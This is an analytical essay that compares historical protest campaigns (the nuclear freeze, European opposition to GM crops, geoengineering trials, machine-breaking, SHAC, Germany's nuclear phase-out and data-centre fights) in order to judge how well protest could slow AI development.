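Local votes gave the freeze campaign its first publicity and showed that Reagan's own voters supported it. But the votes did not bind the federal government, which could easily ignore them. They could also draw money away from organising. In California the campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements and won by 52% to 48%, but one activist complained that it had neglected networks that could produce "100 letters at a moment's notice". Binding votes had more effect in Switzerland, where opponents of nuclear power narrowly lost a referendum in 1979, tried again after Chernobyl, and in 1990 won a ten-year moratorium on building new reactors.

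### Is the freeze a good model for AI?

AI campaigners have begun to copy the nuclear freeze campaign openly. In *Freeze AI!*, published in September, Lovely (2026) recommends it as a model for stopping the race to replace people with machines. He admires its simple demand, its appeal to both parties and its mix of pacifists, retired admirals, unions and churches. Irreplaceable held its "Freeze AI Now" walkout less than a month after the book appeared.

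Lovely is right about the demand. Forsberg avoided campaigns against single weapons because they drew the public into technical arguments. PauseAI's 2024 proposal invites the same kind of argument because it sets limits on parameters and operations, although its slogan does not. In principle, a mutual halt also answers the objection that a rival will continue.

The freeze campaign had a much easier starting point, though. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated over nuclear weapons since the 1950s and had already signed treaties limiting them, so campaigners were asking them to go further. The United States and China have no comparable treaty on AI to build on. Forsberg could also argue that a freeze would preserve a rough balance between the two arsenals. There is no agreed way to measure such a balance in AI, and whichever country thinks it is behind has reason to refuse.

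Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in ownership. The American government paid for all its warheads, so Congress could have stopped production by withholding money. Private companies build the leading AI systems with investors' money, so a government would have to forbid the work to stop it. Those companies also have customers who would notice a halt, whereas voters lost no useful product when the superpowers scrapped their missiles. But private ownership gives campaigners more targets, including investors, employees and state regulators.

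AI protests have so far been much smaller than those of the nuclear freeze campaign. The freeze drew up to a million marchers about two years after Forsberg published her proposal, while PauseAI's largest march, more than three years after the group began, drew about 1,000 at most. Forsberg began with established peace groups and soon had the support of churches with millions of members. Even so, the campaign did not win a freeze. An AI campaign that did as well might get a president who repeats its warnings, a non-binding resolution and a large programme of defensive technology, while companies continue to train stronger models.

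Members of Congress could vote for the 1983 House freeze resolution and then for the MX missile because the resolution left the timing of a freeze to others. Stop the AI Race could face a similar problem, since chief executives who promise to stop once every rival does would also leave the timing to others.

Nuclear power is in some ways a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, since companies sold a useful product and needed a licence to build. Swiss voters imposed a real pause on the industry through the moratorium. But the moratorium could succeed whatever other countries did, because it covered only new reactors in Switzerland. A pause in one country would not be enough for campaigners who fear that any sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone.

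## Did protest stop genetically modified crops and geoengineering trials?

Protest helped keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of almost all of Europe's fields, though not the rest of the world's. It also stopped a test flight for a Harvard geoengineering experiment in 2021, and may have contributed to the experiment's cancellation in 2024. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for instance to make them resist insects. Like AI, they came from powerful companies that expected large profits, and many of their opponents feared harms that had not yet happened.

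### How did Europe turn against GM crops?

Most Europeans paid little attention to GM crops before 1996, though many were suspicious when pollsters asked. *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (Stephan, 2012) cites research from 1994 in which a sizeable majority of Europeans thought farm biotechnology harmful. Even so, tins of tomato paste labelled "genetically altered" outsold every rival in Britain in the summer of 1996, according to *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018).

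Two events then changed the public mood, although neither involved GM food. In March 1996 the British government said that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which damaged trust in food regulators just as the first GM crops were reaching Europe. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Gaskell (2000) recalls in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* that one British newspaper celebrated a world first in its headline, but within a day newspapers were using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days they were writing about designer babies.

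The table shows how opposition to GM food changed between two EU surveys.

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| Austria | 69% | 70% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Britain | 33% | 53% |
| Germany | 44% | 51% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |
| EU as a whole | 39% | 53% |

These figures exaggerate how many people became opponents. They leave out anyone who skipped one of the four questions about GM food or whose answers did not fit one of three common patterns. Gaskell reports that among everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. In 1999, more than half of those surveyed belonged to neither group.

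Governments began banning individual GM crops in 1997. *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006) counts nine bans by six countries on products the EU had already approved. EU scientific reviews found none of the bans justified, but the countries kept them. In June 2005, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked ministers to lift eight national restrictions, and the ministers refused every time, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005).

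Food companies then began to reject GM ingredients. In March 1998 the British supermarket chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would stop using them in its own-brand food. By the spring of 1999 Europe's other big chains and food manufacturers had followed.

The EU approved a GM product in October 1998 and then no more for several years. At a meeting of environment ministers the following June, France asked for a formal moratorium, but Hansard (1999) records that the ministers' legal advisers ruled it out. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg instead declared that they would have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) includes both this declaration and a statement by seven more countries that they would not authorise any GM product until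 it had been shown to be harmless. The two groups made up 12 of the 15 member states. Germany's environment minister, the Green politician Jürgen Trittin, called the result "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had applied a moratorium on GM approvals from June 1999 to August 2003. Approvals resumed, but European farmers still plant GM crops on very little land. In 2016 the only GM crop they could legally plant was an insect-resistant maize, which covered roughly 100,000 hectares in Spain. American farmers had about 72 million hectares of GM crops that year. Europe's refusal did not stop the technology from spreading elsewhere, and the worldwide area grew from 40 million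 hectares in 1999 to 185 million in 2016.

### How could five countries stop approvals?

A company that wanted to sell a GM product in the EU first applied to one member state, which assessed the risks. If another state objected and the dispute could not be settled, the Commission drafted a decision and sent it to a committee of national representatives. If the committee could not agree, the decision went to ministers. Approval at either stage required a qualified majority, with bigger countries having more votes. In 1999 that meant 62 of 87 votes. The five countries behind the June declaration held 30, which left the other ten with 57, five short of a majority.

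Even when countries blocked a vote, the Commission could approve the product itself if ministers had not decided within three months. It did so repeatedly after 2003, when ministers still regularly failed to agree, but it held back before then. The halt therefore depended on the Commission's reluctance as well as the five countries' votes. InforMEA's summary of the WTO case names both.

Countries could also delay approvals without a vote. The procedure had no time limit, so they could keep asking applicants for more information. The state that had received an application could also withhold its final consent after the EU had approved the product. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sent research to sympathetic officials in countries such as Austria and Denmark and put them in touch with scientists. Mohorčich quotes an interview in which one activist recalled that the companies' applications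 were "really quite sketchy, so it was easy to critique them".

### Why were supermarkets the weak point?

Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, credit a small group of activists with changing how people saw GM crops and closing markets to them. Much of their explanation, as Mohorčich summarises it, is about supermarkets. Twenty years of mergers had left Europe with a few large chains that competed fiercely, often on the quality of their food. GM ingredients gave shoppers no obvious benefit. A chain could gain customers by dropping them if even one shopper in 20 would switch stores to avoid them and none would switch to find them.

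Seed companies needed the supermarket chains to reach shoppers, but the chains could find other suppliers. Once supermarkets refused GM ingredients, manufacturers stopped buying them. Farmers, including some outside the EU, then avoided crops they might not be able to sell, and seed companies cut back. The withdrawals also made the public more anxious. People in British focus groups told Gaskell that they had been "eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us".

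*Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) treats this industry structure as a primary reason for the campaign's success in Western Europe. *From Streets to Suites* found that protest also weakened the executives who championed biotechnology within German drug companies and made investment look less certain. Some of these companies then shifted money away from biotechnology projects in Germany.

Stephan finds little evidence for the alternative explanation that European governments were protecting their own companies and farmers from American competition. European companies such as Bayer and Syngenta sold GM products too and lost their home market, and few mainstream farming organisations objected until consumers did.

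The campaign managed all this without big crowds, apparently with no marches of tens of thousands of people against GM food in the late 1990s. Activists drew news coverage with stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. Others destroyed GM crops in trial fields, often in secret, to make research more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but that is weak evidence that sabotage worked, because companies had little reason to test crops that the EU was not approving.

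Harrison estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, that protests raised the probability of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. The estimate seems reasonable because the activists' work with regulators and retailers is well documented. But the mad cow crisis had already frightened the public, and the companies also helped the activists. Schurman and Munro (2010) argue in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* that the industry oversold its products, which gave its opponents more scope to act.

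### Did people object to the risk or to the injustice?

Harrison argues that groups worried about future catastrophes should present them as an injustice, with someone to blame, rather than as a probability. Anti-GM activists often did this, nicknaming Monsanto "Monsatan" and campaigning under the slogan "No Patents on Life". *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation* describes how GM crops became a symbol of free-market policies that protesters already opposed.

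Stephan also thinks that moral objections mattered more than risk, a word that did not come up in many European focus groups. Gaskell partly disagrees, because he found that the wider public cared most about food safety and having no choice. The two views are compatible, because a shopper who cannot tell which food is GM has to accept a risk, however small, that somebody else chose for profit.

The complaint about lack of consent would suit AI protest groups, because a few companies are exposing people to a risk they never agreed to. It might also work better than warnings of extinction, which performed badly in trials of messages about AI. Artists are useful allies here, since companies have trained models on their work without asking.

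### Why did the American campaign fail?

American activists used similar arguments, but *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) judges their impact negligible, while the British movement "effectively closed Britain's market". Food retailing was less concentrated in America, so activists could not change the whole food supply by pressuring a few companies. American regulators judged each product on its safety rather than how it was made. EU law required extra checks for everything made with genetic engineering, which let opponents treat very different crops as a single problem.

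Opponents in the United States also had fewer chances to block GM crops. Federal agencies approved the crops, and individual states had little say. Companies could often notify regulators instead of going through a full environmental assessment.

Timing may have mattered as much. By the time a controversy developed, American farmers had planted millions of acres, and GM ingredients were already in ordinary processed food. Americans also trusted their food regulators more. In 2000, GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed was found in taco shells, but public concern soon faded.

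"Negligible" slightly understates the effect of the American campaigns. They helped keep a GM potato and a GM wheat off the market, and Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz gave up some GM ingredients in 1999. Restaurant chains and caterers told potato farmers that they feared campaigns about their french fries. As in Europe, but on a smaller scale, the pressure worked through a few big buyers that sold a recognisable food directly to the public. Soya and maize for animal feed and processed ingredients had no such buyer, and they made up most of what farmers planted.

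### Who stopped the geoengineering experiments?

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One proposed method is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Researchers in Britain and at Harvard planned small outdoor experiments related to this method, but neither took place.

The British project, SPICE, announced its test in September 2011. The test would have pumped water up a hose to a balloon, without releasing any reflective particles. According to Harrison, the team postponed it on 26 September, and the campaign organisation ETC Group published an open letter against it later that day. The letter, which more than 50 organisations eventually signed, cannot have caused the postponement, although the team acted partly in anticipation of such opposition.

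The SPICE team cancelled the test the following spring. Matthew Watson, the project's lead scientist, cited a conflict of interest, because several of its engineers had applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon. The patent application would have been a problem even if nobody had protested, so this case is weak evidence that open letters work.

Researchers on Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) planned a balloon flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. The research team, Keutsch Group, explained that the flight would test equipment and release no particles. The objections were therefore mostly about where the research might lead and who had a say in it. The Saami are the region's Indigenous people, and the Saami Council warned of catastrophic consequences from the technology in its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering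 related test flights*. It also complained that nobody had consulted them.

Henriksen, Sandahl and Sundström, who led the Saami Council and two Swedish environmental organisations, were among the signatories of the letter, dated 24 February. Harrison dates the letter to 2022, but Geoengineering Monitor's *Saami Council requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* (2021) reported it on 16 March 2021. Harvard's researchers postponed the flight on 31 March, five weeks after the letter. *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021) linked the decision to pushback from the Indigenous group.

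The postponement is good evidence that the letter had influence. The project's advisory committee had recommended suspending the flight until after consultation with the Swedish public, including Indigenous people, and the Saami had complained in their letter that this consultation was missing. The letter reached a committee whose job was to consider such complaints, and the researchers had promised not to fly without its approval. The Saami could also complain on their own behalf, whereas an environmental group would have had to make the same complaint on behalf of others.

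The end of the experiment is harder to attribute. Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx* reports that the team had suspended its work by August 2023, and Harvard announced in March 2024 that Frank Keutsch, the lead researcher, was no longer pursuing it. Scientific American quoted an email in which Keutsch told a reporter that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". ETC Group's *Another defeat for solar geoengineering* (2024) claimed a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations.

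Keutsch had reason to play down a defeat and ETC Group to claim a win. *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Three years without a flight probably made the project less attractive to continue, so the letter may have contributed to the cancellation as well as the delay. But Harvard's research on solar geoengineering continues.

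Universities are also easier to embarrass than companies. In 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur from balloons in Mexico without waiting for approval from any committee. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still led the research.

### Would the same approach work against AI?

AI is in some ways a harder target for protest than GM food was. Shoppers gave up nothing they valued when supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, whereas many people use AI every day and some depend on it for their work. A pause on training stronger models would let them keep the ones they have, so it is easier to defend than a ban on AI. But Europeans kept supporting medical biotechnology while they rejected GM food, because they could see its medical benefits. AI companies can likewise point to medical uses and argue that a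 pause would delay cures.

AI companies also have no equivalent of the supermarket. They sell directly to users and to many kinds of business, and they offer some models free, so a boycott would have to persuade people one at a time. Large businesses that buy AI could pressure the companies, but they have less reason to than supermarkets did. A supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary soya and sell much the same food, whereas a bank that gave up the newest models might fall behind its competitors. If the bank used last year's models instead, it would still be paying the same AI companies. Investors are also less likely to leave after a bad year, since many have accepted losses for the sake of later profits.

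Campaigners may have more influence through employees. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, and within three months Google had said it would not renew the contract. GM activists had no comparable supporters inside Monsanto. AI groups have an opportunity to use such support, but they could lose it if their tactics frighten staff. Sabotaging chip factories, the nearest equivalent to destroying crops, would carry that risk and invite a severe response from governments that consider chips strategic.

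Rivalry between countries, which makes governments reluctant to pause AI, hardly affected the GM campaign. Europe could refuse GM crops without a treaty or fear for its security. The main penalty was a trade dispute over exports that American industry groups valued at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS.

In 2023, AI protest groups arguably had an advantage over earlier campaigners against the biotechnology industry, because AI companies were probably spending less to influence policy than that industry had. The biotechnology industry spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. The $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz is nearly as large by itself, though the comparison is rough because the fund spends on elections and a dollar bought more in 1998. The protest groups have now lost that advantage, but the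 European campaign against genetically modified crops shows that the richer side can lose.

AI protest groups would find the EU's voting rules hardest to reproduce. Companies had to wait when EU governments could not agree on a GM crop, but AI companies can carry on while governments disagree, because the EU does not vote on each new model before its release. The five countries that stopped GM approvals could therefore do little against AI by blocking votes. The EU's AI Act also sets common rules for general-purpose models, which leaves individual members little room for stricter ones. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023 over privacy, but many Italians got round it with software that hid their location, and the block did not affect OpenAI's training runs, which were in another country.

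Governments that control the chip supply have more power to block AI development. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Either government could slow development by stopping exports, but both rely on the United States for their defence and would probably not act against its wishes. The United States could do the most alone, since it has many of the leading companies and strong influence over chip exports. Its states have less power, because a company facing a strict law in California could train its models in Texas.

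PauseAI proposes an agency that would license large training runs, so AI companies would need approval, as seed companies did for genetically modified crops. If a licence needed the votes of many governments, a few doubtful ones could delay it by asking for more evidence, as Denmark and Austria did. But governments would first have to agree to create the agency, and countries that wanted to keep building AI could block that agreement.

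## Which campaigns against technologies failed or backfired?

A campaign against a technology can fail to stop its spread, as the Luddites did with textile machinery. It can also provoke a backlash in law or public opinion, as militant opponents of animal research did in Britain and the United States. Or it can succeed but damage its own wider aims, as when Germany closed nuclear reactors and then burned more coal than it otherwise would have.

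Studies of how protest has restrained technology tend to leave out the failures.

### Did machine-breaking ever work?

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery, mainly between 1811 and 1813. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, and Parliament made breaking knitting frames punishable by death. Hobsbawm (1952) writes in *The machine breakers* that the Luddites' rapid defeat led to a widespread belief that machine-breaking never succeeded.

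Hobsbawm disagreed, partly because many Luddites were fighting for wages rather than against new technology. In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, they broke old and new machines alike to force concessions from employers. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across villages, with no strike funds, had few other ways to stop production. In other places workers did oppose the machines themselves, and sometimes delayed them. Wiltshire cloth finishers rioted in 1802, and according to a petition of 1816, the town of Trowbridge had no finishing machines during the war with France but was now getting more every day.

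The Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830, were a more successful attack on a machine. Farm labourers and village craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking across 45 counties, and attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of 1830. Threshing by hand, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

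In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) found that riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes known to have threshing machines and 13.6% of the others. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth used soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had fewer riots and about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil had no clear relationship with unrest. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

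The evidence that the riots kept machines away is weaker. In *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper revised in 2019, Voth and Caprettini used newspaper advertisements to count threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853. Parishes at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more machines than parishes where riots had occurred. The more distant parishes also had a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots.

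Caprettini and Voth left both results out of their 2020 article. They did not use soil to test either result, so some other difference between the parishes could explain them. Farmers near a riot may also have bought machines but avoided advertising them. The result for inventors excludes the areas around manufacturing centres, where three quarters of patents came from, so it does not show that the riots slowed invention nationally.

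By about 1880 machines threshed nearly all of Britain's corn, according to Collins in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, even though many farmers had put theirs aside after the 1830 riots, some on their landlords' orders. Hobsbawm wrote that after 1830 the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale", but Collins found that they spread faster after 1835, as farms needed more labour, and from 1850 mainly because workers were leaving the countryside. Even then, many farmers at first used machines only for wheat, to avoid displacing too many workers too quickly.

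The riots therefore probably delayed the machines by a few years to a couple of decades, depending on the district. This helped labourers, because there was more other work by the time the machines came back. But the courts passed 252 death sentences, few of which were carried out, and the wage rises that rioters won soon disappeared.

The rioters also had help from the machines' owners. Farmers paid local taxes to support unemployed labourers, which offset part of what a machine saved them. In Wiltshire some farmers left their machines out for the crowd to destroy. Hobsbawm thought it impossible to say how much of the delay was due to the rioters and how much to reluctant employers. AI companies do not directly support the people whose jobs their systems replace, so they have less reason to hold back.

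### How did militancy against animal research backfire?

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in Britain in 1999 with the aim of closing Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. It targeted the businesses that Huntingdon relied on, including its banks, insurers, shareholders and suppliers. Some supporters picketed lawfully, while others damaged property or threatened employees. In 2001, masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director with pickaxe handles.

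For a while the pressure worked. Huntingdon lost its commercial bank, and in 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed listing its parent company's shares. Cambridge University also abandoned a planned primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of security costs. In 2005 a Staffordshire family said it would stop breeding guinea pigs for research, after activists had stolen a relative's remains from her grave.

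Both governments then protected the industry by law. Britain's Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 created offences that apply only to campaigns against animal research. These include committing or threatening a crime, or certain civil wrongs, to make a business break off its contracts with a research organisation, and threatening people connected with such an organisation. Each carries up to five years in prison. In the United States, the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 widened a 1992 law to cover threats and damage aimed at anyone connected with a business that uses animals.

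Protest laws often have several causes, but these laws name the industry under attack, so there is little doubt about what prompted them. Prosecutions that did not rely on them also contributed to the militants' defeat. American prosecutors won convictions against SHAC's American branch and six activists before the 2006 law existed. In 2009, British courts jailed seven SHAC activists for between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail, which was already a crime.

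Some of the backlash came from the public. In 2006 a teenager founded a group called Pro-Test to defend a new animal laboratory at Oxford University, and hundreds of people marched in support. The laboratory opened in 2008. The number of scientific procedures on animals in Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to 4.1 million in 2013, largely because researchers were breeding more genetically modified mice. SHAC closed in 2014, while Huntingdon was still operating.

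SHAC's strategy resembles the pressure on supermarkets that kept GM food out of European shops, but its militants used intimidation, and the government was willing to rescue their target, Huntingdon. The Bank of England gave the company an account when no commercial bank would. Governments that consider AI strategically important might similarly help an AI company that lost its bank or insurer.

The case is a warning against intimidation, not against pressuring a company's suppliers. The American act, for example, exempts lawful boycotts. But laws written in response to the worst conduct can also apply to milder tactics. Blocking a gate can be a civil wrong, so a British law that gave AI companies the same protection might make some blockades serious crimes.

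### What replaced Germany's nuclear power?

Germany closed eight reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates what would have happened if those ten reactors had kept running.

Researchers used machine learning to analyse hourly data on electricity production, demand, weather and fuel prices. They predicted how much each power plant would have produced in each hour from 2010 to 2017 with and without the nuclear closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear electricity. Burning more coal polluted the air around the plants, which increased the risk of death for people nearby.

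Jarvis and colleagues first put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). The total depends heavily on how much money the researchers assign to a life:

0.7 × $12 billion ÷ 1,100 deaths ≈ $7.6 million per death

The later journal version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution still made up most of it, but the figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier estimate.

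Closing reactors also reduces the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of these benefits were far below $12 billion a year. In the journal version they concluded that a policymaker would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

German coal plants' electricity output stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, while the country's renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112 gigawatts. The argument is that the new wind and solar farms would have replaced coal if they had not had to replace nuclear power. This assumes Germany would have built as many of them with its reactors still running, which is reasonable for the years after 2011. Over a longer period, though, the antinuclear movement deserves some credit for renewables, because the Greens, who grew out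 of it, helped pass Germany's main renewable subsidy law in 2000.

The movement won the phase-out, but the extra pollution harmed the health and environment it wanted to protect. emLab's *Out of phase* notes that nuclear plants emit no greenhouse gases when they generate electricity. Closing them therefore also made climate targets harder to meet. Yet in a 2015 survey more than 81% of people in Germany supported the phase-out. Few people can tell whether coal smoke caused a particular death, whereas the Fukushima accident was widely televised. Campaigners may therefore not notice when a victory does harm.

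An AI campaign could have a similar problem. If the United States alone stopped training stronger models, customers might turn to foreign companies, much as Germany imported electricity. The most capable systems might then come from developers with weaker safety rules. A treaty would reduce that risk, but campaigners who won only a national pause would have to consider what would replace American models.

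### How much did protest contribute to the successes?

Harrison estimated the counterfactual influence of protest on 11 outcomes that restrained a technology or set a policy to restrain one. The estimates are ranges in percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of Harvard's geoengineering test | 30–60 |
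| Europe's halt to new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of Britain's geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
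| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

In 1989, a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned nuclear tests in Kazakhstan. The country inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Harrison gives protest only a small share of the credit for its disarmament, because American money and technical help were essential. In Sweden, protesters strengthened public opposition to a nuclear bomb, but the governing party also doubted that it was worth the cost.

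CFCs are gases, once common in spray cans and refrigerators, that damage the ozone layer. American environmental groups publicised the danger from 1974 and helped to bring about the first bans. Economic interests played a larger part in the international rules. The United States stood to gain about $3.5 trillion from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The chemical company DuPont also expected to profit from substitutes, whereas a pause would give AI companies no such substitute to sell.

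The highest range in the table, one to three years, is Harrison's estimate of how much earlier Britain pledged to reach net zero emissions because of Extinction Rebellion's protests. That pledge was a commitment to cut emissions by 2050, while the GM halt stopped new products immediately.

Harrison gives lower ranges for treaties than for national decisions on the same technology. For nuclear arms, the range is 20–40 points for Reagan's change of course and 5–15 for the treaties that followed. For CFCs, it is 5–25 for national bans and 1–10 for international rules. This makes sense because a treaty also needs other governments to agree. The difference is discouraging for PauseAI, which wants an international treaty.

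None of these ranges is a statistical estimate. Harrison spent about two to four hours on each case, warned that the research was shallow, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. Harrison also knew how every case ended, which makes it easy to attribute the outcome to protest.

On the same figures, if protests made Germany's nuclear phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely and the phase-out caused 1,100 deaths a year, the protests' expected contribution was 110 to 330 deaths a year. Both input estimates are uncertain, but anyone who credits the protests with the phase-out should also count its harms.

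### How typical are the successes?

Harrison's list cannot be used to estimate how often protest restrains a technology, because it contains no failures. Harrison looked for technologies that protest might have helped to restrain, and that resembled AI in who was developing them and why people feared them. The list does not include the French movement against nuclear power or the American campaign against GM crops. Even the examples Harrison considered and rejected had been cancelled, including an American supersonic airliner that lost its government funding in 1971.

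Suppose that eight technologies faced protests and were then restrained, and that protest made the difference in four of those cases. A study of only these eight would find that protest worked half the time. The true rate also depends on how many campaigns failed to restrain their technology:

success rate = 4 ÷ (8 + failed campaigns)

| Failed campaigns | All campaigns | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
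| 0 | 8 | 50% |
| 8 | 16 | 25% |
| 32 | 40 | 10% |
| 72 | 80 | 5% |

Every row includes the same four victories. Nobody has a complete list of campaigns against technologies, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The midpoints of Harrison's 11 ranges average about 24 points. That average shouldn't be treated as the likely influence of AI protests, because nobody yet knows whether AI will be one of the restrained technologies.

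### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

Harrison was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, who argued in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* that nobody can hold AI back for long. Suleyman sees AI as a general-purpose technology, one that leads to many other inventions and spreads throughout the economy, like electricity or the printing press. He wrote that "proliferation is the default" for such technologies. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactured goods, but all of them eventually gave in. Suleyman allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception, partly because they are so hard to build.

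Harrison answers that a technology can be long delayed even if it eventually spreads. Suleyman's own examples support this, since some of the delays lasted for centuries. Most people who want an AI pause would accept a much shorter delay. However, these examples are weak evidence that protest works, because rulers imposed the delays.

Harrison also thinks general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison for AI. Individual inventors developed many of them, whereas a few very large companies build the leading AI systems amid rivalry between the United States and China. Nuclear power and GM crops are closer, because powerful companies or governments also backed them. The point about who develops AI is fair, and a government can regulate a few companies more easily than thousands of inventors. But none of Harrison's cases combined large profits, military value and everyday usefulness to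 the degree that AI does. Harrison also argued in 2023 that AI was less entrenched than fossil fuels because it had hundreds of millions of users rather than billions, but more than a billion people now use it.

Suleyman's argument also has a selection problem. People call a technology general-purpose once it has spread through the economy, so a technology that protesters or regulators stopped early would never be on his list. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected nuclear energy to power ships, aircraft and whole cities cheaply. If it had, it would probably now be a standard example of a general-purpose technology that nobody could have stopped.

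Suleyman's list therefore over-represents technologies that spread, while Harrison's includes only those that were restrained in some way. A fairer test would be to take every technology that faced an organised campaign, whatever the outcome, then count how many spread anyway and measure how long each was delayed.

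## Do local fights against data centres succeed?

Local opponents of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, often stop or delay individual projects. They have probably not slowed AI development, because companies can often build the same capacity elsewhere. Fights over single sites are easier to count than campaigns against whole technologies, and databases of these fights include many that the opponents lost.

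### How often do local campaigns stop a project?

The closest large dataset is the Environmental Justice Atlas, which covers conflicts over mines, dams, pipelines, power plants and similar projects around the world. Academics, journalists and activists submit the cases, and each must be based on a published source, such as a newspaper article or a lawsuit. A team at the Autonomous University of Barcelona checks the entries.

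*Environmental conflicts and defenders* (Scheidel, Del Bene et al., 2020) analysed the 2,743 conflicts that the atlas had published by March 2019. Protesters helped get the project cancelled in 11% of them, and the two sides negotiated an alternative, such as a new pipeline route, in 10%. Half of the conflicts had begun in 2008 or later, and some will have ended in cancellation since the analysis, so 11% is not a final success rate.

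| Conflicts in which opponents | Projects cancelled |
|---|---|
| Did anything at all (every case) | 11% |
| Mobilised before the project went ahead | 17% |
| Used fewer than five kinds of tactic | 7% |
| Used ten or more kinds of tactic | 16% |
| Sued and formally objected to the environmental assessment | 15.5% |
| Did all of this: started early, used ten or more tactics, sued and objected | 26.7% |

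Campaigns that began early won about twice as often as those that began once a project was under way. Scheidel and colleagues suggest that cancelling is cheaper before a company has spent much money, and that opponents have more chances to intervene during planning. Lawsuits alone made no significant difference. Opponents won something in 34% of the 1,220 cases that went to court, but a court victory can bring compensation without stopping the project.

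The 26.7% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 101 conflicts, about 27 of which ended in cancellation. The margin of error runs from roughly 18% to 35%. Scheidel and colleagues also did not adjust for other differences between the campaigns. Large movements have enough people to try many tactics but might have won with only a few, and campaigns that collapse early don't have time to try many.

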